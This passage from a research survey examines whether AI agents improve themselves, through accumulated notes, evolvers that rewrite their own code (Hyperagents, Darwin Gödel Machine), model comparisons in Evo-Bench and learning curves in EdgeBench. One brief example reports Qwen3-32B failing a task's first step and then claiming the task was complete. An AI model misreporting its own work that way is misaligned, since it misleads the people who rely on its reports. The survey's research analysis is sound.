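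Yang and colleagues traced the causes of 159 wrong answers given during development. In 48% of cases, the user had never stated the necessary fact. In 31%, the fact was in the model's context but the model chose the wrong answer. In 16%, the system had failed to write the fact down, and in 4% it had failed to find it. Better note-taking and retrieval could therefore have corrected only about a fifth of the errors.

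### New information or better use of old information?

Notes can give a model new information, which has to come from outside, or help it use information it already has. In principle, a model could produce the second kind of note by thought alone. Much of the gain on AppWorld seems to come from information about the apps. *ExpHarness* (2026) describes another system that writes notes for AppWorld. Its instructions call for specific details of the interfaces and rule out generic advice. One of its examples of a good note is that the music app's login function requires an email address and a password as named arguments. A cleverer model could not deduce this but could look it up in AppWorld's documentation, so the note saves the agent a search or a mistake.

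The source of the notes also affected ACE's results on AppWorld. Without correct answers, notes from the training tasks raised completion of the normal test tasks from 63.7% to 75.0%, and of the harder ones from 41.5% to 54.4%. Notes that the agent wrote during the test, starting with none, gave 67.9% and 61.4%. On the harder tasks, experience with the tasks themselves helped more than notes from the training set. A general improvement in how the agent worked should have carried over more fully from the training set.

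The two finance benchmarks suggest that both kinds of gain occur. When ACE adapted before the test, removing the correct answers eliminated nearly all of its gain on FiNER but reduced its gain on Formula only from 18.0 to 15.5 points. FiNER depends on conventions about 139 labels, which a model has to learn from examples if it doesn't already know them. For Formula, the model apparently knew most of the necessary finance and arithmetic, and the notes helped it apply them. The results may also differ because a model can check a calculation more easily than a label.

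Reglos allows a more direct comparison. Qwen3.8-27B scored 40.0% on PersonaMem-v2 without any memory and 49.3% with the user's conversation history in its context, so the new information added 9.3 points. When Yang and colleagues added their instructions on how to use memories, such as ignoring outdated preferences, the score rose another 6.3 points to 55.6% because the model made better use of the same history.

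The effect of repeated attempts can be mistaken for either kind of gain. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) controls for this by running the same model with and without its notes over several visits to a task. On AppWorld, keeping the notes raised the second-visit score by 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1 (standard error 0.041). In Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code, the benefit faded after the third visit. By the eighth, the version without notes was ahead by 0.016, no more than the standard error. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect long notes to add little in games with a fixed strategy, where one rule may be enough.

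### When a note is worth keeping

A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that a note applies to a fraction m of later tasks and is correct with probability q. Where it applies, it adds b points to the expected score if it is correct and subtracts h points if it is wrong. Reading it also costs c points on every task, because it takes up space and attention. The note raises the average score if

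m × (q·b − (1 − q)·h) > c

For example, suppose b and h are both 20 points and c is 0.2 points. A note that applies to 10% of tasks and has a 90% chance of being correct adds 1.6 points, or 1.4 after subtracting c for reading the note. If it applies to only 1% of tasks, as it might in a varied benchmark like Toolathlon, it adds 0.16 points, which is less than c. If its chance of being correct is 50%, it has no benefit, however often it applies.

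Recurring tasks increase m, and clear feedback increases q. Curation can remove notes that are wrong or rarely useful, and a good search system reduces c by showing each note only when it applies. An agent can control how it curates and searches its notes, and it can run experiments to improve its feedback, but it usually cannot choose how similar its tasks are.

The fraction m also tends to fall as the notes accumulate, because the agent meets the most common problems first. In ACE, one pass through AppWorld's training tasks raised the average score by 14.4 points, and up to four more passes added 2.6. If each pass's gain was the same fraction r of the previous pass's gain, r was about 0.15. The later passes offered little new information because they used the same tasks, and the evolver never became better at learning from tasks it had already seen.

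## Does an improved agent become better at improving itself?

An agent can become better at improving itself, at least from a weak start. In the clearest test so far, researchers let an agent revise the code it used to write revisions, then applied that code to an unfamiliar task, grading mathematics solutions. Within 50 rounds, the revised code produced graders with a median accuracy of 62%, while the original code rarely produced one that worked at all. But after improved and original agents had each revised themselves for 200 rounds, they performed almost equally well.

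### Coding agents that edit their own code

An agent that gets better at programming might also get better at improving itself, because its harness is a program. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from the same year, adds an archive. A coding agent edits its own code, the system tests the new version on programming tasks, and any working version in the archive may later produce another. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DGM raised its success rate on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

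Such systems rely on the assumption that skill at programming exercises carries over to self-modification. This is plausible, but an exercise comes with a description of what the code should do, while an agent that modifies itself must first work out why it failed and what to change. The DGM handled much of this with a handwritten prompt that had a model read the record of a failed task and propose one improvement. The agent then carried out the improvement, but it could not edit the prompt. The assumption is much weaker outside programming, since an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily get better at editing code.

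### A solver and an evolver in one program

A hyperagent is a single program that contains a solver and an evolver, and the evolver can edit the whole program, including its own code. The first version is deliberately simple. Its solver sends the task to a model once and returns the reply. Its evolver has a command line, a file editor, the results of earlier versions and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

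The models stay frozen, and the solver and evolver sometimes use different ones. On tasks other than programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the revisions, while GPT-4o did the paper-review tasks and o4-mini graded the mathematics.

As in the DGM, an archive keeps every version that runs. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to

w_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α_i − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + n_i)

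Here α_i is the version's score between 0 and 1, α_mid is the average score of the best three versions, and n_i is the number of working versions it has produced. A version that scores exactly α_mid and has produced four working versions gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 0.2 lower but has produced none gets 0.12, so the system regularly returns to weaker versions that it has not explored.

In the main experiments, the agents could not change this rule, the tasks, the scoring, the models or the number of rounds. In Yuan's terms, the improving mechanism was inside the agent, but the standard for judging it was outside.

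Zhang and colleagues ran each system five times, for 100 rounds, on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the solver predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and the held-out task was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The table gives median held-out scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

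| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| First version, no revisions | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, original evolver throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than the versions without an archive or without changes to the evolver. But the paper-review scores exaggerate the difference. The first agent scored zero because the scoring program could not read its answers, and fixing the format was part of the improvement. One later agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent with readable answers and no judgement would probably score about 0.5. The robotics result is better evidence, since the first agent sometimes wrote a reward function that worked. In robotics, the 95% confidence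 interval was 0.355 to 0.436 with an evolver that could change and 0.180 to 0.348 with the original evolver.

The hand-adapted DGM performed almost as well as the full system, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Letting the agent redesign its own evolver therefore worked about as well as having a person adapt the DGM's fixed prompt to each task. This saves human work, but it does not show that the agent found a better way to improve than a person would.

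### Tools the agents built for their own use

Several agents wrote software to keep records without being asked. One evolver built a tracker that compared the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before. Another saved its conclusions in a memory file. According to its notes, version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, while version 66 judged only 52% correctly because it accepted 94% of them. The evolver attributed this to changes in version 65 and responded by writing explicit criteria for rejection.

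An evolver also learned to plan around its budget. Its instructions favoured major redesigns with more than five rounds left, and bug fixes and cautious changes with two or fewer. Like the spreadsheet agent's new rule for writing lessons, these edits are self-referential because they change how the agent produces later revisions. Such edits do not help everywhere, since a memory for the optimiser gave no reliable benefit in Yusen Hu's experiments on AppWorld.

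In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule for picking parents, which was initially random. In every run, the agents rediscovered a standard method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. These runs averaged 0.491 on the two tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. With five runs each, none of these differences was statistically significant.

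### Moving the evolver to mathematics

After 100 rounds both the solver and the evolver have changed, so a higher score does not show whether the evolver has improved. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested evolved agents from the paper-review and robotics runs on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The solver gave each solution one of four grades, and its score was the share that matched an expert's. During this test the evolver could rewrite the solver, but changes it made to itself did not carry over from round to round. Their measure, improvement@50, is the gain in score from the starting solver to the best one found in 50 rounds. They chose the best solver by its score on a separate validation set.

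To find out which part of the agent mattered, they moved the solver and the evolver one at a time, resetting the other to its original code.

| Part moved to the new task | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Solver only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Evolver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

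This is close to the test that the third meaning of "capability gain" requires. The old and new evolvers used the same model, started from the same solver and had the same number of rounds, and the new one did far better in all five runs. Its advantage held when the subject changed, so it could not have consisted of facts about papers or robots. Evolvers from the hand-adapted DGM gained almost nothing on the same task, which suggests that their earlier success depended on the prompt people had written for them.

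The starting solver again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain reflects how reliably an evolver finds and fixes a basic fault. One run with only the solver transferred reached 0.56, so even the original evolver could sometimes achieve most of the gain. The result would be stronger if both evolvers had started with a solver that already worked. The researchers also picked the evolved agents whose descendants had improved most in the earlier runs, so these agents were among the best in their archives rather than typical.

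### Does the advantage accumulate?

In the next experiment, the evolver could keep changing. After 200 rounds on mathematics grading, agents that began with the transferred code reached a median of 0.640 (95% confidence interval 0.550 to 0.720), and agents that began with the original code reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvements can accumulate from one run to the next, and note that gains get harder at higher scores. But the agents without a head start nearly caught up with those that had one, which should have pulled further ahead if better evolvers were also better at improving themselves. The transferred agents had also reached 0.630 in 50 rounds with a fixed evolver, and reached only 0.640 in 200 rounds with an evolver that could improve. The transferred code saved a lot of time, but both groups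 apparently reached a similar limit, which could come from the model, the tasks or the search.

Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred evolver with ProofAutoGrader, a grading prompt designed by people, and ran it for another 200 rounds. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, a modest gain over a strong starting point. Because the comparison is with the unrevised grader, it does not show how much the evolver's earlier experience contributed.

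According to the paper, its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". In its experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate group, tested Hyperagents in *Beneath the Surface* with a newer model, GPT-5.4, in both roles. The tests used 97 tasks in a simulated bank and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and each agent attempted every task eight times. Starting from each of two existing harnesses, Hyperagents raised the average success rate by 5.2 and 6.6 points on the banking tasks and by 1.8 and 2.7 points on the command-line tasks.

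They also tested Agentic Harness Engineering, a method that revises the solver's harness but cannot change its own revision procedure. Its four gains were 5.4, 5.9, 4.4 and 2.1 points, an average of 4.5, compared with 4.1 for Hyperagents. An editable revision procedure therefore brought no visible advantage here. However, the methods differ in other ways, and these agents started with harnesses that already worked, which left fewer basic faults for a better revision procedure to fix.

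Wang and colleagues then took several agents from each of four archives and used the same procedure to generate further revisions of each. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the archives. Since every agent was revised the same way, this result concerns how much room each one left for improvement, not its skill as an evolver. The result helps explain why removing the archive did so much harm in the Hyperagents experiments, since a system that always builds on its latest or best version can abandon a more promising one.

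### Seven models as evolvers

If better agents make better evolvers, a stronger model should write more useful revisions than a weaker one. Lin and colleagues tested this with seven models on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software faults, MCP-Atlas has 500 requests that require several online tools, and SkillsBench has 86 tasks in 11 fields. Each model served as the evolver for three solvers, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The table gives each evolver's average effect on the solvers' scores in percentage points. The last two columns show how six of the models did as solvers on SWE-bench Verified, without revisions and with revisions from the best of three evolvers.

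| Model | As evolver: SWE-bench | As evolver: MCP-Atlas | As evolver: SkillsBench | As solver: first score (%) | As solver: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 74.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 73.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 66.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 26.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
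| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 | – | – |

The best and worst evolvers were never more than 3.1 points apart, and their order changed between benchmarks. Qwen3-32B could fix only 3.6% of the software faults itself, but its written advice helped other models slightly more than Opus 4.6's did. On the data-query task described earlier, skills from Opus 4.6 and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B contained the same five steps and differed only in implementation details.

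The averages combine solvers that gained very different amounts. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained at least 14.3 points from every evolver, while Opus and Sonnet never gained more than 3.6. Which model served as the evolver mattered much less than whether the solver was the kind of model that benefits from written procedures. If almost any sensible procedure is enough for Qwen3-235B, a better evolver has little room to outperform a weaker one.

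Chance also makes the order of the evolvers hard to interpret. SkillsBench has only 86 tasks, so each is worth 1.2 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B ranked first on it mainly because Sonnet scored 31.4% with Qwen's skills, but Opus scored only 26.7% with Qwen's skills, Opus's lowest result with any evolver. The scores also average over the whole task sequence, including tasks the solver attempted before the evolver had written much, which makes differences between the final harnesses look smaller.

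Strong solvers gained little on SWE-bench Verified, probably because they already solved most of what they could. The weakest solver had the most room to improve but gained only 4.4 points. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a relevant skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When they opened one, Qwen3-32B followed the advice 14% of the time and Opus 76%. In one case, Qwen3-32B loaded a procedure for turning an essay into an audiobook, failed at the first step, never tried the listed alternatives, and reported that the task was complete.

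Solvers between these extremes gained the most, though the pattern was less regular on the other benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B gained the most on MCP-Atlas (7.0 points), and Haiku 4.5 gained the most on SkillsBench (15.1 points).

### Nine models that rewrite a whole program

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between evolvers. The solver is always DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its first harness is a short loop with one tool for running commands and another for submitting an answer. An evolver can rewrite any of the harness's code. It has up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours, and can test its revisions on 160 tasks. Huang and colleagues then test the final harness on 448 other tasks.

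| Evolver | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first harness) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
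| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Human-built harnesses | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol added 16.6 points, almost three times as many as Gemma-4-31B, and came within 1.2 points of the human-built harnesses. The human result combines three systems, one for each kind of task, while each evolver had to produce a single program for all three. GPT-5.6 Sol handled this by writing a router that sends each kind of task to its own prompts and tools. It also built tools for searching the web and cleaning up the pages it found.

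Huang and colleagues observed that most evolvers found good designs early, then made little further progress or did damage. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 had the highest average best-so-far scores on the 160 practice tasks, at 51.4 and 51.0, but GPT-5.6 Sol, at 50.1, produced a better final harness. They infer that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 reached good designs quickly and often made harmful edits later. The comparison is only suggestive on its own, because the final harnesses were scored on different tasks and a design can also do well on the practice tasks by fitting their peculiarities.

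Seven of the nine models stopped before using all 20 rounds, usually because they proposed code that did not run or kept repeating the same reasoning. In a separate test, doubling the budget from 24 to 48 hours and from 10 to 20 rounds raised the final scores of both Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2. But Kimi K2.7 Code used every round in the main comparison and still finished second to last. Each model ran only once in that comparison, so small differences in the ranking may not be reliable.

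### Why the two studies disagree

The studies gave their evolvers different tasks. Lin and colleagues let them edit skills, as well as prompts and memories on MCP-Atlas, but not tools or control code. To write a useful procedure, an evolver may need to do little more than read a record of a failed task and state what was missing. The evolvers in Evo-Bench had to write working software and keep it working through many revisions. A small model that can describe a missing step may still be unable to build a reliable web-search tool.

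The Evo-Bench scores support this explanation. The overall score gives equal weight to five source benchmarks, two of which test search. Search accounts for about 8.1 of the 10.4 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma-4-31B. On office tasks, where no evolver found a tool that made a large difference, the nine models were only 3.9 points apart and Gemma came third. Lin and colleagues found a similarly narrow spread and changing order. Evolvers seem to differ most when the first harness lacks something important that is hard to build.

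A longer run also gives an evolver more chances to use its skill, because it can test a design, find out why it failed and try again. In Lin and colleagues' set-up, each batch of tasks was new, and the evolver could not request a test of an edit before committing it.

Huang and colleagues also chose their tasks to reveal differences between harnesses. They ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 harnesses that AI models had evolved earlier. For each task, they calculated how well a harness's score on it correlated with that harness's average score on all the other tasks. They discarded 397 tasks with a correlation of zero or less and, at each level of difficulty, favoured the tasks with the highest correlations. This selection removes tasks that only the solver's ability can affect, which is reasonable for a test of evolvers, but it also makes gains larger than they would be on an ordinary mixture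 of tasks.

The task selection may also favour particular evolvers. The 12 harnesses came from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and three of these models later took the top three places. If each model tends to build the same kinds of tool, the chosen tasks may suit those tools. But the three are strong models in general, so they might have led on any selection.

### What each result implies for the gain ratio

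In the rough model from earlier, the gain ratio r is the growth in the evolver's skill multiplied by the change in the supply of useful edits. If strong and weak models make equally good evolvers, a more capable agent is barely better at improving itself, so r depends almost entirely on the supply of edits, which usually shrinks. If evolvers differ as much as they do in Evo-Bench, growing skill could offset some of that decline.

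Suppose one round of revisions moves an evolver a tenth of the way from a weak model to a strong one, while the supply of useful edits falls by 20%. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B added 6.8 points and Claude Opus 4.6 added 7.4, so a tenth of the difference raises the evolver's skill by less than 1%, and r, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's, is about 0.81. In Evo-Bench, Gemma added 6.2 points and GPT-5.6 Sol added 16.6, so a tenth of the difference raises skill by about 17%, and r is about 0.93. The gains shrink in both cases, but if r stayed constant, the total gain would be almost three times as large in the second.

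The assumption of a tenth is arbitrary, and neither study measured it. Both studies compared different models, and GPT-5.6 Sol differs from Gemma in knowledge and reasoning that editing a harness cannot supply. Both also kept the evolver's own harness fixed, so an evolver could not use what it built to write the next revision. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about a single frozen model whose harness improves. Even if a stronger model did not make a better evolver, better tools and records still might, as they did for the transferred evolvers in the mathematics test.

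One part of Evo-Bench comes closer to self-improvement because GLM-5.2 served as both evolver and solver. Its score rose from 38.0 to 48.4. With Qwen3.7-Max as the evolver, GLM-5.2 reached only 42.7, and its score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. But even as its own evolver, GLM-5.2 wrote its revisions from a separate harness that it could not change.

### One model in both roles

Two systems from 2026 remove that separation, at least in part. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) uses one frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, at three levels. The model plays text-based games using a harness, rewrites the harness as an "evolver", and rewrites the evolver's strategy as a "meta-evolver". The code that runs the meta-evolver stays fixed, which prevents an endless series of levels. To keep the model's playing ability constant, Zhou turned off its extended reasoning during games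 and turned it on during revisions.

Scores rose on four games of moderate difficulty, by 15.0 percentage points on MiniHack, 25.0 on TextWorld, 33.0 on Crafter and 39.3 on BabyAI. The revisions brought no improvement on NetHack, a much harder game, which Zhou attributes to the limits of the model and to feedback that was not informative enough for the evolver. These figures compare the final harness with the first one, so they do not isolate the meta-evolver's contribution. An evolver with a fixed strategy might have achieved much of the same gain.

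*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) made the loop more direct by having the same frozen model, running on the same version of the harness, attempt 60 tasks from five benchmarks and then edit the harness's code. Starting from a 49-line harness, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95 points on held-out tasks after five rounds, and GLM-5.3 gained 5.26. These gains put both about level with commercial, human-built harnesses for programming agents. Three separate runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of one another.

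For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all of the gain came from attempts that had previously crashed or run out of time. The first harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and a single search could exceed the model's input limit. Once the agent learned to shorten long outputs, its score on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark it had not practised on, rose from 34% to 90%. On four other unfamiliar benchmarks, its average score rose by only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. With GLM-5.3, more than half of the gain came from tasks it had previously answered incorrectly, so fixing crashes and timeouts is not the only way an agent can improve.

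An agent that can shorten long outputs should also read the records of its own failures more easily, and Xu's design lets that benefit carry over to the next revision. But Xu did not compare this design with one in which the evolver keeps its original harness, so the gains could have come from five rounds of ordinary debugging.

The weaker model in each family did worse as its own evolver. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.93 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.23. This supports Evo-Bench's finding that the evolver's ability matters when the work involves code. Mistakes were especially harmful in Xu's system because it accepted any revision that ran, without checking whether scores had improved.

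Luna's problems began with a feature that deleted old messages when a conversation became too long. It sometimes deleted information the model still needed, so the model repeated work and its sessions grew longer. Luna attributed the repetition to keeping too much history and, over the next three rounds, cut the amount it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. By then, the harness was deleting the user's requests in tasks with a simulated user. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 6% to 31%. The same harness also ran the sessions in which Luna revised its code, so the fault could have made its later diagnoses worse.

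## Do the gains grow, level off or reverse over many rounds?

In the largest experiments on long runs, agents gain most at the start and less in each later hour or round. Some agents that keep adding notes end up doing worse than they would with no notes.

### A learning curve averaged over 134 tasks

In *EdgeBench*, ByteDance Seed (2026), a research team at the Chinese company ByteDance, collected 134 tasks on which an agent can keep improving its work for at least 12 hours. The tasks include analysing scientific data, writing large programs, proving theorems and playing games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each. An agent can test its work locally and submit it to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns feedback.

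The team tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, with three 12-hour runs per model on each task. Some runs were longer, with 80 tasks lasting 28 hours and 18 lasting 72 hours. In total, the agents worked for about 38,000 hours. For each model, the team took the best score so far at each moment and averaged it over the tasks. The averages closely followed the curve

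S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time since the start of the run and S(t) is the average best score on a scale from 0 to 100. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling. The exponent β controls how the improvement is spread over time. The agent needs 81 times as long to reach 90% of the ceiling as to reach 10% if β is 1, but only 9 times as long if β is 2.

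The curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's 12-hour average, and at least 99.3% in the longer runs. When the team fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining scores with a typical error of less than one point. But three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the data support the general shape more strongly than this formula.

Single runs were much less regular. In one task, an agent running on GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 attempts, but only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. It gained about 5 points between the first and fourth hours, then more than 7 in the next hour, when it calibrated its model of the source. It then slowed, taking the remaining seven hours to gain another 7 points. The results up to the fifth hour could have suggested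 that the agent was accelerating.

### What happens when the time doubles

The average scores of Claude Opus 4.8 show how the gains shrink:

| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |

Doubling the time from 2 to 4 hours added 6.7 points, or 3.4 per extra hour. Doubling it from 6 to 12 hours added 3.2 points, or about 0.5 per extra hour. If each two-hour period counts as a round, the gains after the first round were 6.7, 2.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4 points, so the gain ratio r stayed below 1 throughout.

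A curve of this form that passes through the scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours has a ceiling of about 54 points, a t_mid of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. It gives 51.3 points at 12 hours, which matches the measured score. On the same curve, doubling the time to 24 hours would add only about 1.5 points.

ByteDance Seed proposes an explanation in which progress does feed on itself. Each task consists of many small parts, and finishing some parts makes others easier, as a program that runs is easier to debug than one that doesn't. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, then

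dx / d(log t) = β · x · (1 − x)

The factor x represents the finished work the agent can build on, and 1 − x represents the work that remains. The logarithm comes from assuming that each further level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do. If each level takes ten times as much searching as the last, an agent that searches at a constant speed needs about ten times as long.

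The hourly rate of progress is β · x · (1 − x) / t. For most of the run, dividing by t slows progress more than the feedback speeds it up, so a self-reinforcing process can still slow down. The team's derivation shows only that this mechanism could produce the curve, and it would fail for tasks with strong bottlenecks, where one difficult step holds up progress.

### Continuous runs, restarts and longer context

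A rising best score does not prove that an agent is learning, because more attempts also give it more chances to get lucky. One experiment separated learning from luck by giving Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six independent two-hour attempts, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1, so the agent's accumulated experience was worth 6.9 points more than the extra attempts.

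Some of that experience was in files and some was in the context window. On 42 tasks, the team compared context windows of 1 million and 200,000 tokens, with the same access to files. The larger window was ahead by 5.8 points after 2 hours and by 4.4 after 12. Files did not fully replace text that the model could read directly, but the larger window's advantage did not grow with time.

A smaller test used the Ralph loop, in which each session starts with an empty context. On 14 tasks, every new session read and updated a progress file, to which the software added the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 points with this loop and 42.6 with the standard set-up, which kept one session going. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 without it. Each task was run at most three times, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Scores were higher with the loop on some tasks and lower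 on others. GPT-5.5 scored 48.8 with the loop and 30.2 without it on a task about battery data, but 41.7 with the loop and 62.5 without it on one about software architecture. Overall, agents that restarted from a written file did about as well as agents that kept one session going, which supports the 2023 claim's point about persistence.

### Faster learning in newer models

ByteDance Seed also found that learning speed, the number of points a model gains in two hours, grew exponentially across successive model releases. It compared models released since September 2025 on 18 tasks where their first attempts had similar scores, averaging about 7 points. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend line through the two leading models at each date doubles roughly every three months.

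This growth comes from replacing the model. Each point on the trend line is a different frozen model that started the tasks from scratch, without notes from earlier models. A larger share of newer models' attempts set a new best score, though newer models did not always submit more attempts. The trend is not evidence that an agent running on GPT-5-Codex would have become eight times faster by working for 221 days. The 12-hour curves suggest otherwise, because each agent gained less per hour as it accumulated experience.

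### Limits of the curve

A best-so-far score can never fall, so this method cannot detect a reversal. If an agent ruined its program in the ninth hour, the curve would go flat. The scores are also capped at 100, which would hide any runaway growth. The fitted ceiling applies only to the range of times the team measured, and a much longer run might make new approaches possible.

Each run covers a single task, which is the most important limit on what the results can show about compounding. An agent might learn a better way to organise its experiments during one task, but the team did not pass that lesson to an agent starting another. The curve therefore shows how quickly agents improve a piece of work, but not whether they get better at making improvements.

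### Why revisions stop adding up

Loops that revise a harness over many tasks also tend to level off, as most evolvers did in Evo-Bench. *What 1k Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents*, published in May 2026 by the programmer Henry Pan (megadragon9), describes more than 1,000 experiments in which an agent tried to improve a harness for Terminal-Bench. The agent could propose a useful one-time change, but after a couple of weeks Pan concluded that continuous improvement was mostly a problem of running the experiments well, because the system has to decide which changes it can safely build on. This is one practitioner's experience, and Pan did not present it as a benchmark result.

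In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on three benchmarks of questions about past conversations. In each method, an AI agent or model revises a memory system over many rounds. For every revision, they counted how many questions it repaired (wrong to right) and how many it broke (right to wrong). The table shows these counts for one benchmark, LoCoMo, as percentages of all questions, for revisions in the first and second halves of the runs. The last column shows how many wrong answers became right when the researchers tested an unchanged system twice.

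| Method | Repaired, early | Repaired, late | Broken, early | Broken, late | Repaired by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolveMem | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 8.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| MemPro | 6.7 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| GEPA | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

Across the three benchmarks, the researchers compared early and late revisions in 18 settings. Late revisions corrected wrong answers less often than early ones in all 18, and in 16 they made at least as many correct answers wrong as they corrected. The loops could reject such revisions, so their scores levelled off instead of falling.

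Revisions can break questions that the system used to answer correctly, because they change parts that every question shares. For example, a new instruction meant for questions about dates also enters the context when the user asks about a name. In the three loops that Fang and colleagues examined most closely, the revision had changed the memories the system retrieved for 427 of the 499 broken questions. Revisions aimed at the part of the system that caused the most failures repaired far more questions than other revisions but did not reliably break fewer.

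A simple model shows why this leads to a plateau. Suppose that a system answers a share p of questions correctly, and that each revision repairs a share k of the wrong answers and breaks a share h of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

Δp = (1 − p) · k − p · h

Suppose each revision corrects k = 20% of wrong answers and breaks h = 5% of right ones. A system at 50% accuracy then gains 7.5 points from a revision. At 80%, there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to break, so the two effects cancel out. Gains stop when accuracy p reaches k / (k + h), and until then each gain is 1 − k − h times the previous one, or 0.75 times in this example. If the easy repairs then run out and k falls to 10%, a revision at 80% accuracy lowers it by 2 points, so a loop that accepts every revision would lose accuracy.

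### Gains that are mostly noise

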